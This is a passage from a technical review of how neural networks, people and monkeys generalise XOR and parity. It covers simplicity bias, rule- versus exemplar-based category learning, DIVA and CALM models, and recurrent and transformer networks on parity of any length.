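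In another version, 10% of the points had a linear coordinate too close to zero to determine the class, so using that coordinate alone could give at most 95% accuracy. Each slab coordinate still allowed 100%, but the networks kept relying on the linear one. This result is stronger than the one in which XOR and x3 fit the data equally well, because here the bias lowers accuracy even on data like the training set.

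Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later replaced the hand-picked features with a general definition for such networks. The proof does not address how often ordinary data contain features this cleanly separated. Shah and colleagues presented the wider consequences as a conjecture.

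### When a network learns both features

In the experiments above, the network can use either feature to produce its one output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, instead trained a network to output both features. The easy feature was the value of one input bit out of 32, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but it eventually output both perfectly on new inputs.

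Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless found that the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation across the network's last hidden layer than the parity did. When they plotted that layer along its two main directions of variation, the inputs fell into two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the parity was barely visible. Someone looking at that plot alone would wrongly conclude that the network had learned only to copy one bit.

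Part of the gap comes from learning order, since training the parity first narrowed it, although the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because a nonlinear feature can be built in several ways. XOR, for example, can be built like the sum network or like the difference network, which produce different patterns in the hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern of the parity's four input bits toward the parity, the gap remained for features trained together but disappeared when the parity was trained first. *Representation biases* (2025) repeats this explanation and notes similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

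The bias isn't universal. The networks ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

These results limit what one can infer from a network's hidden activity, but they don't show that the weaker feature matters less to its answers. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden activity along the direction for parity, the parity answers flipped and the easy answers did not change. Flipping the parity answers took a smaller shift than flipping the easy ones.

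### Preferring a feature and generalising by a rule

A network may copy x3 because x3 is easy to learn, or because it compares new inputs with stored examples and x3 counts toward their similarity. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. In their illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. A learner trains under one of three conditions and then classifies a green circle, which it has never seen.

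| Condition | Training examples | Expected from a rule-based learner | Expected from an exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on preferred feature | depends on preferred feature |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

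In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner favours. The tie between XOR and x3 is an example. In the zero-shot condition, circles are new, and only colour can guide the answer. Partial exposure adds a purple circle, labelled a fep. A rule-based learner still uses colour, because feps can have either shape. For an exemplar-based learner, the green test circle matches a dax in colour and a fep in shape, which supports both labels.

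Dasgupta and colleagues measured feature preference as accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 50%. They measured exemplar-based generalisation as the drop in accuracy from the zero-shot condition to the partial-exposure condition.

The first experiment used points scattered around the corners of a square, where neither feature is easier than the other. A linear classifier showed no drop, while a Gaussian process, which classifies by similarity to the training points, showed a large one. A network with two hidden units fell in between, and wider networks had drops closer to that of the Gaussian process. The linear classifier also showed a drop when its inputs included the product of the two features, which is the term XOR needs. A penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero removed this drop.

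For film reviews, the intended feature was whether the review was positive, and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film". A small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, classified the unseen combination correctly 84% of the time in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% with partial exposure. It scored 19.7% under cue conflict, so the word was easier for it to learn than the sentiment. The experiments on photographs of faces used six pairs of attributes and image networks of many sizes. The drop in accuracy from zero-shot to partial exposure was larger when the distractor was easier to learn, but there was still a drop on average after adjusting for this, and network size made no difference.

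The drop depends on which combinations the learner sees, which a single correlation between the intended feature and the distractor doesn't capture. Partial exposure creates a correlation of 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation but different proportions of the four combinations, and accuracy on the missing combination stayed close to the zero-shot level.

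In this work, "rule-based" means using as few features as possible. By that standard, a learner that copies x3 is more rule-based than one that computes XOR, which needs two inputs. The measure is useful when the designer's rule is the sparsest one that fits the data. Otherwise, a learner can get a perfect score for rule-following after learning the wrong rule.

### Short formulas

So far, "simple" has meant linear, low-degree, or made of few straight pieces. The simplicity of a Boolean function can also be measured by the length of a logical formula for it in disjunctive normal form (DNF). *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, as does Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), in more detail.

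A literal is an input or its negation, such as x1 or "not x2". A clause joins literals with AND, and a DNF joins clauses with OR. In this form, XOR is

(x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2).

Mingard defines a function's complexity as the number of literals in its shortest disjunctive normal form (DNF), and also allows the whole formula to be negated. Copying x3 takes one literal. The XOR of two bits takes four literals, in two clauses. The parity of k bits takes k·2^(k−1) literals, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven.

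The networks in this work have one hidden layer, and their weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit stands for one clause. A weight of 1 on an input means the clause contains that input, −1 means it contains the input's negation, and 0 means it contains neither. For XOR, the construction reproduces Ma's difference network. The number of non-zero weights into the hidden layer equals the number of literals in the formula.

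Mingard took such networks with four inputs and drew their weights at random 100 million times. Functions with short formulas came up far more often than complex ones, and parity came up less often than other functions with formulas of the same length.

For the three-input tie, the network is small enough to count every weight setting. With four hidden units and Mingard's way of drawing weights, it has 1,062,882 settings, of which 51,838 fit the four training rows. Of those, 23% copy x3, the largest share of any function, and 2.6% compute the intended rule, XOR of x1 and x2. A learner that picked at random among the settings that fit would copy x3 about nine times as often as it would compute XOR.

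Mingard compared several methods of finding weights that fit functions of seven bits. The main method makes random changes to the weights and mostly keeps those that don't increase the error. It learned parities of up to four bits from part of the truth table, so it can learn XOR hidden among five irrelevant bits, and the bias against XOR matters only when a simpler rule also fits the data.

Adding weight decay, a penalty on non-zero weights, strengthened the preference for short formulas. This improved accuracy on new rows for parities of up to four bits, and on four-bit parity the network learned exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula. On six- and seven-bit parity, accuracy was at chance or below without the penalty, and adding it did not fix this. On seven-bit parity, more training data lowered accuracy on the remaining rows.

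Thornton's misleading neighbours probably explain this. If 96 of the 128 rows are in training, a withheld row has on average about five of its seven neighbours among them, all with the opposite answer. Formula length also favours the wrong answer. The full DNF for four-bit parity needs 32 literals, but if the correct answer for a withheld row is 1, dropping that row's clause leaves a formula of 28 literals that still fits the other 15 rows. The same is true of a withheld row whose answer is 0, using the negated formula. So a learner that always chose the shortest DNF would get every withheld row of parity wrong, whereas one that preferred the shortest sum of products would get it right.

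Gradient descent can't train these networks directly, because their weights change in whole steps, and Mingard acknowledges the gap between them and ordinary networks. Some evidence does come from networks with continuous weights. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, trained such networks by gradient methods and found that the hidden units aligned with the clauses of the target formula, although many other networks fit the data equally well. However, their formulas use each input at most once, whereas XOR uses each input twice. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied which Boolean functions ordinary deep networks favour before training. The thesis draws on that work to show that starting from more widely spread weights can weaken the preference for simple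 functions, but the networks then generalise poorly, so weakening the preference does not solve the problem of ambiguous data.

### Breaking the tie

The most direct remedy is to collect examples on which the rules disagree. Adding the row (0, 1, 0) with label 1 rules out copying x3, but eight functions still fit the data, including one that copies x3 everywhere except on that row. Determining the function completely requires all four missing rows.

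In a large dataset, a few such examples may have little effect on what the network learns. Hermann and Lampinen's network relied more on the easy feature even though that feature was wrong on a fifth of the training examples. A big network can also memorise a handful of exceptions, as the networks in Xu and colleagues' theorem memorised wrong labels, and still use x3 for everything else.

More variety can even hurt if it covers only some combinations. In the face photographs, Dasgupta and colleagues withheld blond men from training and taught a network to recognise whether a face was male. The network classified blond men correctly 60% of the time when training included blond women, because blond hair was then evidence that a face was female, and 75% of the time when blond women were removed. Adding some examples of the missing combination worked better than removing examples of a neighbouring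 one to get the same correlation. Removing a combination also works only if the learner can do without it, and a learner needs all four combinations to learn XOR.

Reweighting gives more weight in training to the rare examples where x3 disagrees with the label. If x3 matches the label on 95% of examples, giving each of the other 5% a weight of 19 makes copying x3 no better than guessing, since it is then right on exactly half the total weight. If x3 matches the label on every example, there are no disagreements to reweight. A function that fits every training example also does so under any weights, so reweighting can't exclude "x3 plus memorised exceptions", though it may make training less likely to end there. The designer must also have noticed x3 already to know which examples to reweight. Balancing the data isn't always enough either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*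 (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, because some groups' examples are more complex for networks than others'.

A designer who knows that x3 is irrelevant can leave it out of the input. This solves the problem if x3 is a warning light, but the colour of an object in a photograph is harder to remove. Weight decay and penalties for using extra features help when the intended rule is the shortest one that fits, but in the three-input tie they favour copying x3. Shah and colleagues found that two standard methods for making networks more robust also failed on their datasets. One was averaging several networks, which doesn't help if they all depend on the same feature. The other was adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs slightly altered to cause errors.

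Training the harder feature first is more promising, given how it changed the representations in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. But to train XOR first, a designer would need data in which x3 doesn't determine the label, and such data would already distinguish XOR from the simpler rule.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) is a recent example of work on built-in structure. No training method can guarantee the intended rule from the four tied rows alone, because all 16 functions fit them equally well. The guarantee has to come from further examples or from an assumption about the rule. For the sensors, that assumption is that the warning light doesn't matter.

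## Comparisons between people and networks

When people or networks learn from examples, several rules fit the examples but may give different answers for a new case. People can state a rule and apply it to the new case, or judge the case by its resemblance to ones they remember. *Rules and Resemblance* (Couchman, Coutinho and Smith, 2010) describes a 1984 experiment by Kemler Nelson in which either method worked. People who set out to learn the categories tended to adopt a rule about one feature, while those who picked them up incidentally tended to go by overall resemblance. A network that gives the same answers as people may therefore not be following a rule, because the people may have judged by resemblance.

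### How hard XOR is for people and monkeys

The standard experiment dates from 1961, when Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects varied in shape, colour and size, with two values of each. If we ignore which feature plays which part, there are only six ways to divide such a set, known as Types I to VI. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, describes them. Four matter here:

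- Type I depends on one feature, such as colour.
- Type II is the XOR of two features, and the third is irrelevant.
- Type IV has two opposite prototypes, 000 and 111, and each object belongs with the one it matches on at least two features.
- Type VI, in Kurtz's description, has no regularities, so people can only memorise it.

The last description isn't quite right, because Type VI does have a rule, though not one that people readily find. The rule is three-bit parity, which *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* calls a "complicated three-way XOR".

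People learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, and Type VI most slowly. A single threshold unit would produce a different order, since it can learn Type IV but not Type II. A learner that relied on overall resemblance would also produce a different order, because similar objects share a category less often in Type II than in Type IV. Of the three objects that differ from a given object in a single feature, only one shares its category in Type II, compared with an average of 1.5 in Type IV.

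Selective attention could also explain people's advantage on XOR, without a rule. Someone who memorizes the objects but attends only to the two relevant features has four combinations to remember instead of eight. ALCOVE, a network that stores examples and learns how much weight to give each feature, reproduces the human order of difficulty in this way.

Kurtz suspected that the order also depended on unusually obvious features. He used patterned squares with subtler features, such as a smooth or dotted texture, and XOR lost its clear advantage over Type IV. Average accuracy during learning was 71% for XOR and 72% for Type IV. More XOR learners than Type IV learners completed a block of 12 trials without errors (44% against 26%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

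In a second experiment, with five features instead of three, half of the XOR learners reached that standard. At the final test, 80% of the XOR group scored either above 90% or below 65%, split about evenly between the two ranges. Kurtz took this all-or-none result as what a logical rule would be expected to produce. However, networks can show a similar pattern. The accuracy of Barak and colleagues' networks on sparse parity also jumped suddenly.

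Instructions also affect how hard people find XOR. Kurtz and others found in 2013 that the 1961 order held when they told people to look for rules. Without that instruction, XOR was about as hard on average as Types III to V. Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen report in *A Cognitive Category-Learning Model of Rule Abstraction, Attention Learning, and Contextual Modulation* that this average combined some people who did better on XOR than on Type IV with others who did worse.

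In *Category learning in rhesus monkeys*, Smith, Minda and Washburn (2004) gave monkeys the 1961 tasks. Schlegelmilch and colleagues note that the monkeys learned XOR more slowly than Type IV. A learner that relied on overall resemblance would show the same order. In later experiments, reported in *The Learning of Exclusive-or Categories by Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Humans*, Smith, Coutinho and Couchman (2011) varied the number of features across three levels, and both species kept making errors on XOR at every level. They concluded that monkeys and people expect categories to be linearly separable, and that people sometimes overcome this expectation through language. However, a learner that relied on overall resemblance would also keep making errors on XOR, so the errors aren't specific evidence that either species expects linear separability.

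### Four symptoms and two exact rules

How quickly people learn XOR is weak evidence of what they have learned. In *Generalization by humans and multi-layer adaptive networks*, Pavel, Gluck and Henkle (1988) therefore compared how people and a network classified new cases.

They asked 78 Stanford undergraduates to imagine that they were medical interns learning to diagnose two diseases. Each patient's chart listed four symptoms with two possible values, such as tense or relaxed muscles, so we can write it as four bits. Training used eight of the 16 possible charts:

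- Disease A: 1111, 1100, 0111, 1000
- Disease B: 0010, 0001, 1010, 0101

The XOR of the last two symptoms classifies all eight charts correctly, because those symptoms match in every A chart and differ in every B chart. Each of the first two symptoms alone classifies six of the eight correctly.

The students got feedback after each diagnosis. They trained until they had diagnosed every chart correctly in two successive blocks of 16, or had completed 15 blocks. Forty of the 78 reached the criterion. Everyone then diagnosed all 16 charts twice without feedback.

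Training included every combination of the last two symptoms, so no learner had to infer a missing row of the XOR truth table. As in the sparse-parity experiments, the new charts tested whether the learner had found the relevant inputs.

Besides XOR, another rule fits all eight training charts. If the third symptom is 1, the second symptom determines the diagnosis; otherwise, the first does. In both cases, a 1 means disease A. The two rules disagree on every new chart.

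| New chart | XOR of last two symptoms | Three-symptom rule | Training charts one symptom away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | A | B | one A, two B |
| 0011 | A | B | one A, two B |
| 0100 | A | B | one A, one B |
| 1011 | A | B | one A, one B |
| 1110 | B | A | two A, one B |
| 1101 | B | A | two A, one B |
| 0110 | B | A | one A, one B |
| 1001 | B | A | one A, one B |

On the four charts where the nearest training examples favour one disease, that disease is the one XOR rules out, so people who gave XOR answers throughout can't have been judging by overall resemblance.

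According to the paper's text, 38% of the students who reached the criterion generalised by XOR, which would be 15 of the 40, but a figure labels the XOR group as 16 people. On either count, more than half of the successful learners generalised in some other way. Of the 256 possible sets of answers to the new charts, 14 accounted for 85% of the students, so they weren't simply guessing.

Some people classified every training chart correctly, then gave the opposite of XOR's answer on every new chart. The three-symptom rule gives the same answers, so this pattern doesn't necessarily indicate confusion.

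Errors during training suggest that the students began by using the first two symptoms. They found 1111 very easy and 1000 very hard. The first two symptoms both point to disease A in 1111 but conflict in 1000. Pavel and colleagues concluded that even the students who ended up with XOR began this way. Hermann and Lampinen's networks were similarly biased toward the easy feature.

A student could give an XOR pattern of answers without using a rule, by comparing each new chart with remembered ones while attending only to the last two symptoms. On those symptoms, every new chart would match two training charts exactly, and both would have the disease that XOR gives.

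Pavel and colleagues tested the idea that the smallest network able to do the task should generalise best. That network has two hidden threshold units. They used linear programming to list all its solutions instead of training it. The 18 solutions gave eight different sets of answers to the new charts. Only three of the eight occurred among the students: XOR, its exact reverse, and a rare third pattern.

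The network's answers, averaged over its 18 solutions, were closer to those of the students who had failed to reach the criterion than to those of the students who had reached it. Networks with more hidden units could produce more of the human patterns, but also produced more patterns that no student had given. Limiting a network's size is therefore not enough to make it generalise as people do. The experiment does not show how networks trained by backpropagation would generalise, because it gives every solution equal weight, including any that training would rarely reach.

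### A missing quadrant of XOR

To test whether people complete XOR on their own, an experiment has to leave one of the four combinations out of training. Conaway and Kurtz (2017), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, did this with squares that varied in size and shade. Each feature had seven values, so the squares formed a grid, and the training examples came from only three of its four quadrants.

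Two opposite quadrants belonged to one category, as (0, 1) and (1, 0) do in XOR. A third quadrant, corresponding to (0, 0), belonged to the other category, and the fourth, corresponding to (1, 1), was missing. People who completed XOR would put the missing quadrant in the same category as the third, while people who had learned OR would put it with the first two.

Distance favours OR because the middle of the missing quadrant is closer on average to the two-quadrant examples (1.67 units) than to the one-quadrant examples (3 units). These are city-block distances, which add the difference in size to the difference in shade, with each feature scaled from −1 to 1.

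Thirty undergraduates at Binghamton University each had 96 training trials, with instructions that didn't encourage them to look for a rule. They then classified all 49 squares in the grid, including nine from the missing quadrant, without feedback. Nine people completed XOR, which Conaway and Kurtz defined as choosing the one-quadrant category for at least six of the nine squares. Twenty chose the nearer category, and one person fell in between. The two groups had been equally accurate in training.

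Two-thirds of the people therefore did much the same as Thornton's networks had done with a withheld row of parity, although Marcus contrasted people with networks.

The nine people who completed XOR are a problem for exemplar models, which classify a new item by its similarity to stored examples. In the Generalized Context Model, the best known of these, similarity falls exponentially with distance. If the rate of decline is 1 per unit, an example 1.67 units away has a similarity of about 0.19, and one 3 units away about 0.05. If memory holds the same number of examples from each category, the model would choose the nearer category about 79% of the time. A slower decline brings this closer to 50% but never below it.

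Changing how much attention the model gives to size or shade can't reverse the preference either. The missing quadrant matches one of the two-quadrant category's clusters in size and the other in shade, but it matches the one-quadrant category's cluster in neither, so that cluster can't become the nearest.

Guessing probably doesn't explain the scores of the nine apparent XOR completers. Someone who guessed on nine squares would score six or more about a quarter of the time and four or five about half the time. A group of guessers should therefore include about twice as many people with four or five as with six or more, but only one of the 30 participants scored four or five.

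Conaway and Kurtz tested more directly whether people were guessing, using a larger grid with three more untrained regions even farther from the training examples. Eight of 30 new participants completed XOR, and those eight also classified squares in the distant regions consistently. If they had guessed in the missing quadrant because it was unfamiliar, they should have guessed in the more distant regions too.

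Another possibility is that some people had learned a new feature, such as which diagonal of the grid a square lies on, which would make the missing quadrant resemble the one-quadrant category. In a third experiment, Conaway and Kurtz asked 31 people to rate how similar pairs of squares were. Of the 14 who completed XOR, only two rated the missing squares as more similar to the one-quadrant examples than to the two-quadrant ones.

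This makes it unlikely that people came to see the squares differently. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that people learned a feature and used it only for classification, since someone can know that two squares lie on the same diagonal and still judge them to look very different.

### How DIVA produces both answers

Conaway and Kurtz had predicted both groups with a network called DIVA (divergent autoencoder). An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. DIVA has one hidden layer and a separate set of outputs, called a channel, for each category. Backpropagation trains the correct category's channel to reconstruct each example more accurately. DIVA then tends to put a new item in the category whose channel reconstructs it with less error.

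An idealised version with the three rows of XOR shows how this can lead to either answer. Suppose the hidden layer passes on a single number, h, equal to x1. The class 1 channel learns from (0, 1) and (1, 0). In both, x2 is the opposite of x1, so the channel can reconstruct them perfectly by outputting (h, 1 − h).

The class 0 channel is trained only on (0, 0), where h is always 0. It could learn to output (h, h), or to output (0, 0) whatever the value of h. Both solutions fit its one example perfectly.

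| Input | Class 1 channel | Squared error | Class 0 channel using h | Squared error | Class 0 channel ignoring h | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1), withheld | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Both versions of the network classify the training rows correctly. On the withheld row, the version whose class 0 channel uses h has less error for class 0, so it completes XOR. The other version has less error for class 1, so it gives the same answer as OR. An intermediate version, whose class 0 channel outputs (a, a) when h is 1, completes XOR if a is between about 0.3 and 1.

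The starting weights and the order of the examples determine which version a training run reaches. Conaway and Kurtz ran DIVA 2,000 times at each of many settings. The share of runs that completed XOR varied widely between settings and was highest with two to five hidden units, fast learning and small or moderate starting weights. In every run they examined that had completed XOR, all the hidden units represented just one of the two features.

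DIVA and Thornton's networks both learn by backpropagation, but Thornton's had to produce only a label, while DIVA has to reconstruct the features. DIVA therefore learns how the features vary together within a category. The relation between size and shade is the same on both sides of the one-quadrant category's diagonal, so a channel that has learned this relation can apply it to the missing quadrant. How a network treats a missing case therefore depends on what its designer trains it to output as well as on the examples.

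### Remembered examples and rules

The people who chose the nearer category may have been using a rule rather than similarity. If the one-quadrant category consists of small, dark squares, the missing squares are large and bright. The rule "small and dark" excludes them from the one-quadrant category, and the equivalent rule "large or bright" includes them in the two-quadrant category. Only a longer rule for the two-quadrant category, "small and bright, or large and dark", excludes them from that category and so completes XOR.

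This is hard to explain with theories in which people try short rules first. One such theory is RULEX, in which people form simple rules about single features and remember occasional exceptions. Nosofsky and Palmeri extended it to features with continuous values. Conaway and Kurtz pointed out that a preference for short rules would lead people to choose the nearer category, just as an exemplar model would. Neither kind of theory by itself explained the two groups.

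In 2022, Robert Nosofsky, who developed the Generalized Context Model, and Mingjia Hu replied with new versions of the experiment and a comparison of several models. They considered whether people might keep learning during the test. Someone who guesses on the first square from the missing quadrant may remember the square and the guess. The next square from that quadrant is closer to the remembered square than to any training example, so it tends to get the same answer. A few early guesses could then divide people into two groups, each answering consistently, without anyone having learned XOR.

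Conaway and Kurtz had anticipated this. They found that people's later answers often differed from their early ones, and that some people who completed XOR had put the first missing square in the other category.

Nosofsky and Hu found that neither learning during the test nor a mixture of people using different logical rules could explain the full results by itself. A model combining the two did much better. In this model, some people rely on remembered examples and keep learning during the test, while others apply a simple rule. It fitted the data considerably better than DIVA.

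Nosofsky and Hu also pointed out that Conaway and Kurtz had shown that DIVA often completes XOR with some settings, but not that any one setting could also classify the training squares accurately and match people's answers in the distant regions. They added that the diagram used to explain DIVA gave a hidden unit a value of −1, which the network's S-shaped units can't output. This error affects only the diagram, since the idealised version of the mechanism above needs only values between 0 and 1.

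A simpler model is enough for the first experiment, which didn't test the distant regions. Either the mixture of rules or the exemplar model with learning during the test fits it reasonably well, and the mixture of rules needs fewer adjustable parameters. The result that nine of 30 people completed XOR therefore rules out memory for examples only if that memory stops changing when the test begins.

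Nosofsky and Hu presented their mixture as a proof of concept. It assumes that people can already form the rules and doesn't explain where the rules come from. Schlegelmilch and colleagues tried to explain this with a model called CAL (category abstraction learning). *CALM* (Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen, 2018) presents an earlier version of the model, with its equations.

CALM learns a simple rule about one feature, partly through a process called contrasting. When trained on a small square that belongs to one category, it also strengthens the link between large squares and the other category. If the rule then fails whenever a second feature has a certain value, CALM keeps the rule but reverses it in that context.

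Of the three rows of XOR, (0, 0) and (1, 0) fit the rule "answer with x1". The row (0, 1) breaks it, because x1 is 0 and the answer is 1. CALM can learn to reverse the rule whenever x2 is 1. For the remaining row, (1, 1), the rule gives 1 and the reversal changes it to 0, which is the correct XOR answer.

CALM can also store an exception as an example, so it can produce the other group too. How strongly it contrasts affects how readily it learns to reverse a rule. Schlegelmilch and colleagues assume that instructions to look for rules strengthen contrasting, which would also explain why those instructions make XOR easier.

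CALM's designers say it contains no explicit rules, only associations between features and categories. But they built in the most important step. To reverse a rule, CALM multiplies the rule's prediction by a positive or negative number that depends on the other feature, and when values are coded as −1 and 1, XOR is a product of this kind. CALM's success is therefore evidence that people may have such an operation, but not that they learn it from the examples.

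### Same answers, different mechanisms

A model can match people's average answers without matching any individual. If 30% of people always complete XOR and the rest never do, the average is the same as if everyone completed it on a random 30% of the squares. But in the second case, only about one person in 40 would choose the one-quadrant category for six or more of the nine squares, so the nine people in the first experiment would be very hard to explain.

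Palmeri and Nosofsky compared RULEX with ALCOVE. Both models predicted people's average answers to new items extremely well, but each had difficulty with some of the patterns in individuals' answers.

Individual answers rule out more models but still don't identify a single mechanism. A person might complete XOR by applying a rule they could state, by noticing that size and shade are positively correlated in one category and negatively correlated in the other, or by reversing a simpler rule in one context. A person who chooses the nearer category could equally be comparing the item with remembered examples or applying the rule "large or bright". If a network and a person give the same answers, they compute the same function over the cases tested, but possibly by different mechanisms.

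Other evidence narrows the possibilities. The errors in Pavel and colleagues' experiment showed which symptoms people tried first, and the similarity ratings made it unlikely that the missing squares had come to look different. Pavel and colleagues also asked the students how they had made their diagnoses, although someone can state a rule afterwards that played no part in their answers.

Testing the same people again could help distinguish DIVA from the explanation that people use a mixture of strategies. If everyone resembles a DIVA network with the same settings, chance differences in starting weights and training order determine who completes XOR. People who completed it with squares would be no more likely than anyone else to complete it with unfamiliar materials. If people instead differ in strategy and keep the same strategy across tasks, the same individuals should complete XOR both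 times.

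## Parity on inputs longer than those in training

Parity is defined for strings of any length, but a layered network with 20 inputs can classify only 20-bit strings. Its boundary divides a 20-dimensional space, which contains no 40-bit strings.

A network that accepts strings of any length can still learn something tied to the training lengths. Suppose it trains on 20-bit strings, averages the bits, and learns which averages go with an odd count of 1s. An average of 0.55 means eleven 1s in a 20-bit string, which is odd, but twenty-two in a 40-bit string, which is even. A 40-bit string can also have an average of 0.525, which never occurs with 20 bits, so the training data don't determine the network's answer. Such a network could classify every 20-bit string correctly and still do no better than guessing on 40-bit strings.

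### The step-by-step procedure

One procedure works at every length. It keeps a single bit of memory, the state, which starts at 0. For each bit of the string, new state = old state XOR next bit, and the last state is the parity. Here it is on the string 10110:

| Step | Old state | Next bit | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

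The string has three 1s, and the final state is 1.

Each step of this procedure uses one row of the two-input truth table, so a longer string only repeats the same four cases. The string 0101 goes through all four. A learner that uses the procedure has therefore already seen every case it needs. Thornton's networks, in contrast, took in all four bits at once, so a row missing from training was a combination they had not seen.

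A recurrent network reads one bit at a time, applying the same weights at each step and carrying the values of its hidden units over to the next. The hand-built sum network can serve as the step, with the old state s and the next bit x as its inputs. The new state is ReLU(s + x) − 2·ReLU(s + x − 1). If the state starts at 0, it is always exactly 0 or 1, so two states are enough for a string of any length.

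The weight of −2 has to be exact, though. With −1.9, two 1s leave the state at 0.1 instead of 0, a third takes it to 0.91, and the "even" and "odd" values drift towards each other. With a cutoff of 0.5, this network is right on every string with up to twenty-nine 1s, so testing it on 20-bit strings would not reveal the fault. With thirty or more 1s, it always outputs 1.

The earlier threshold network, built from OR and "not AND" units, avoids the drift because its output is exactly 0 or 1 even when the weights are slightly off. A network needs a similar way to stop small errors from growing if it is to work on inputs of any length.

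### Recurrent networks trained on short strings

Training can find such a solution. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on all strings of up to 10 bits, about 2,000 in total. Its error fell to zero on much longer strings too, and they tested it on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

To see what the network had learned, the researchers treated its hidden activity after each string as a state and recorded which state each further bit led to. The result was a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. Early in training, the states formed a tree with a separate branch for every string, equivalent to a stored table. Once the network fitted the training data, states began to merge. The final automaton still had many more than two states, but a standard method for removing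 duplicate states reduced it to the two-state machine in the procedure above.

Merging explains how the network can be right on strings it has never seen. Suppose that from any state reached by a short string, each further bit leads to another state reached by a short string. Longer strings then reach no new states. If the network is also right on all the short strings, an odd string and an even one can't share a state, and the answers stay right at every length. A network that computed quarity, the function that matches parity only up to a cutoff length, would have to track length, so its states could not all merge this way.

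van Rossem and Saxe's explanation for the merging is that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings need the same answers from some point on, and the network already has one of them right, moving the other's state closer also improves its answers. In their experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and both members of every pair required the same output whatever bits came next.

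In van Rossem and Saxe's analysis, states merge only if there are enough training strings and the starting weights are small enough. They varied both and tested the networks on 100-bit strings. Every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on the long strings jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary between settings. A network with a perfect training score could therefore have either stored a table or learned the two-state machine.

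A recurrent network applies one operation to every bit in turn, so its design supplies part of the rule. Training still has to find the operation and what to remember. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes parity as trivial for a recurrent network that reads the bits one by one. But when the network received all the bits at once and could take no extra steps, its average error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

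### What a transformer can represent in one pass

A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel. It stores a list of numbers for each position, and each layer updates these lists in two stages. First, in attention, each position takes a weighted average over other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. Then a small layered network processes each position separately. The input also includes position encodings, which mark where each symbol is. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so in a single pass a transformer can't use a separate step for each bit of a long string.

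Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, under two formal models of attention, no transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this limit in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* In one model, each attention unit looks at a single position, so it can't combine evidence from the whole string. In the other, attention averages over positions, so changing one of n bits can change the result at another position only by an amount proportional to 1/n. Flipping one bit of a 1,000-bit string always reverses its parity, but it might move an average only from 0.500 to 0.501.

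In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak found a way around Hahn's bound using layer normalisation, which real transformers include. Layer normalisation divides each list of numbers by its spread. If the spread is tiny, the division magnifies tiny differences, and the bound no longer holds. Chiang and Cholak used this to construct a transformer that computes parity, but they could not train a transformer to reach the same solution. A small change to one of the constructed transformer's parameters also greatly increased its error.

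*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) mentions another construction, in which the small network at each position memorises whether a number is odd or even. If that network has a fixed number of ReLU units, the construction works only up to some count, as with the odd-sum rule.

### Why training rarely finds it

Hahn and Rofin argue that the fragility Chiang and Cholak noticed is unavoidable. Their argument uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped individually. For a function that returns the first bit, this is 1. For majority, which tests whether most of the bits are 1, it grows with the square root of the string's length. For parity, it equals the length, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

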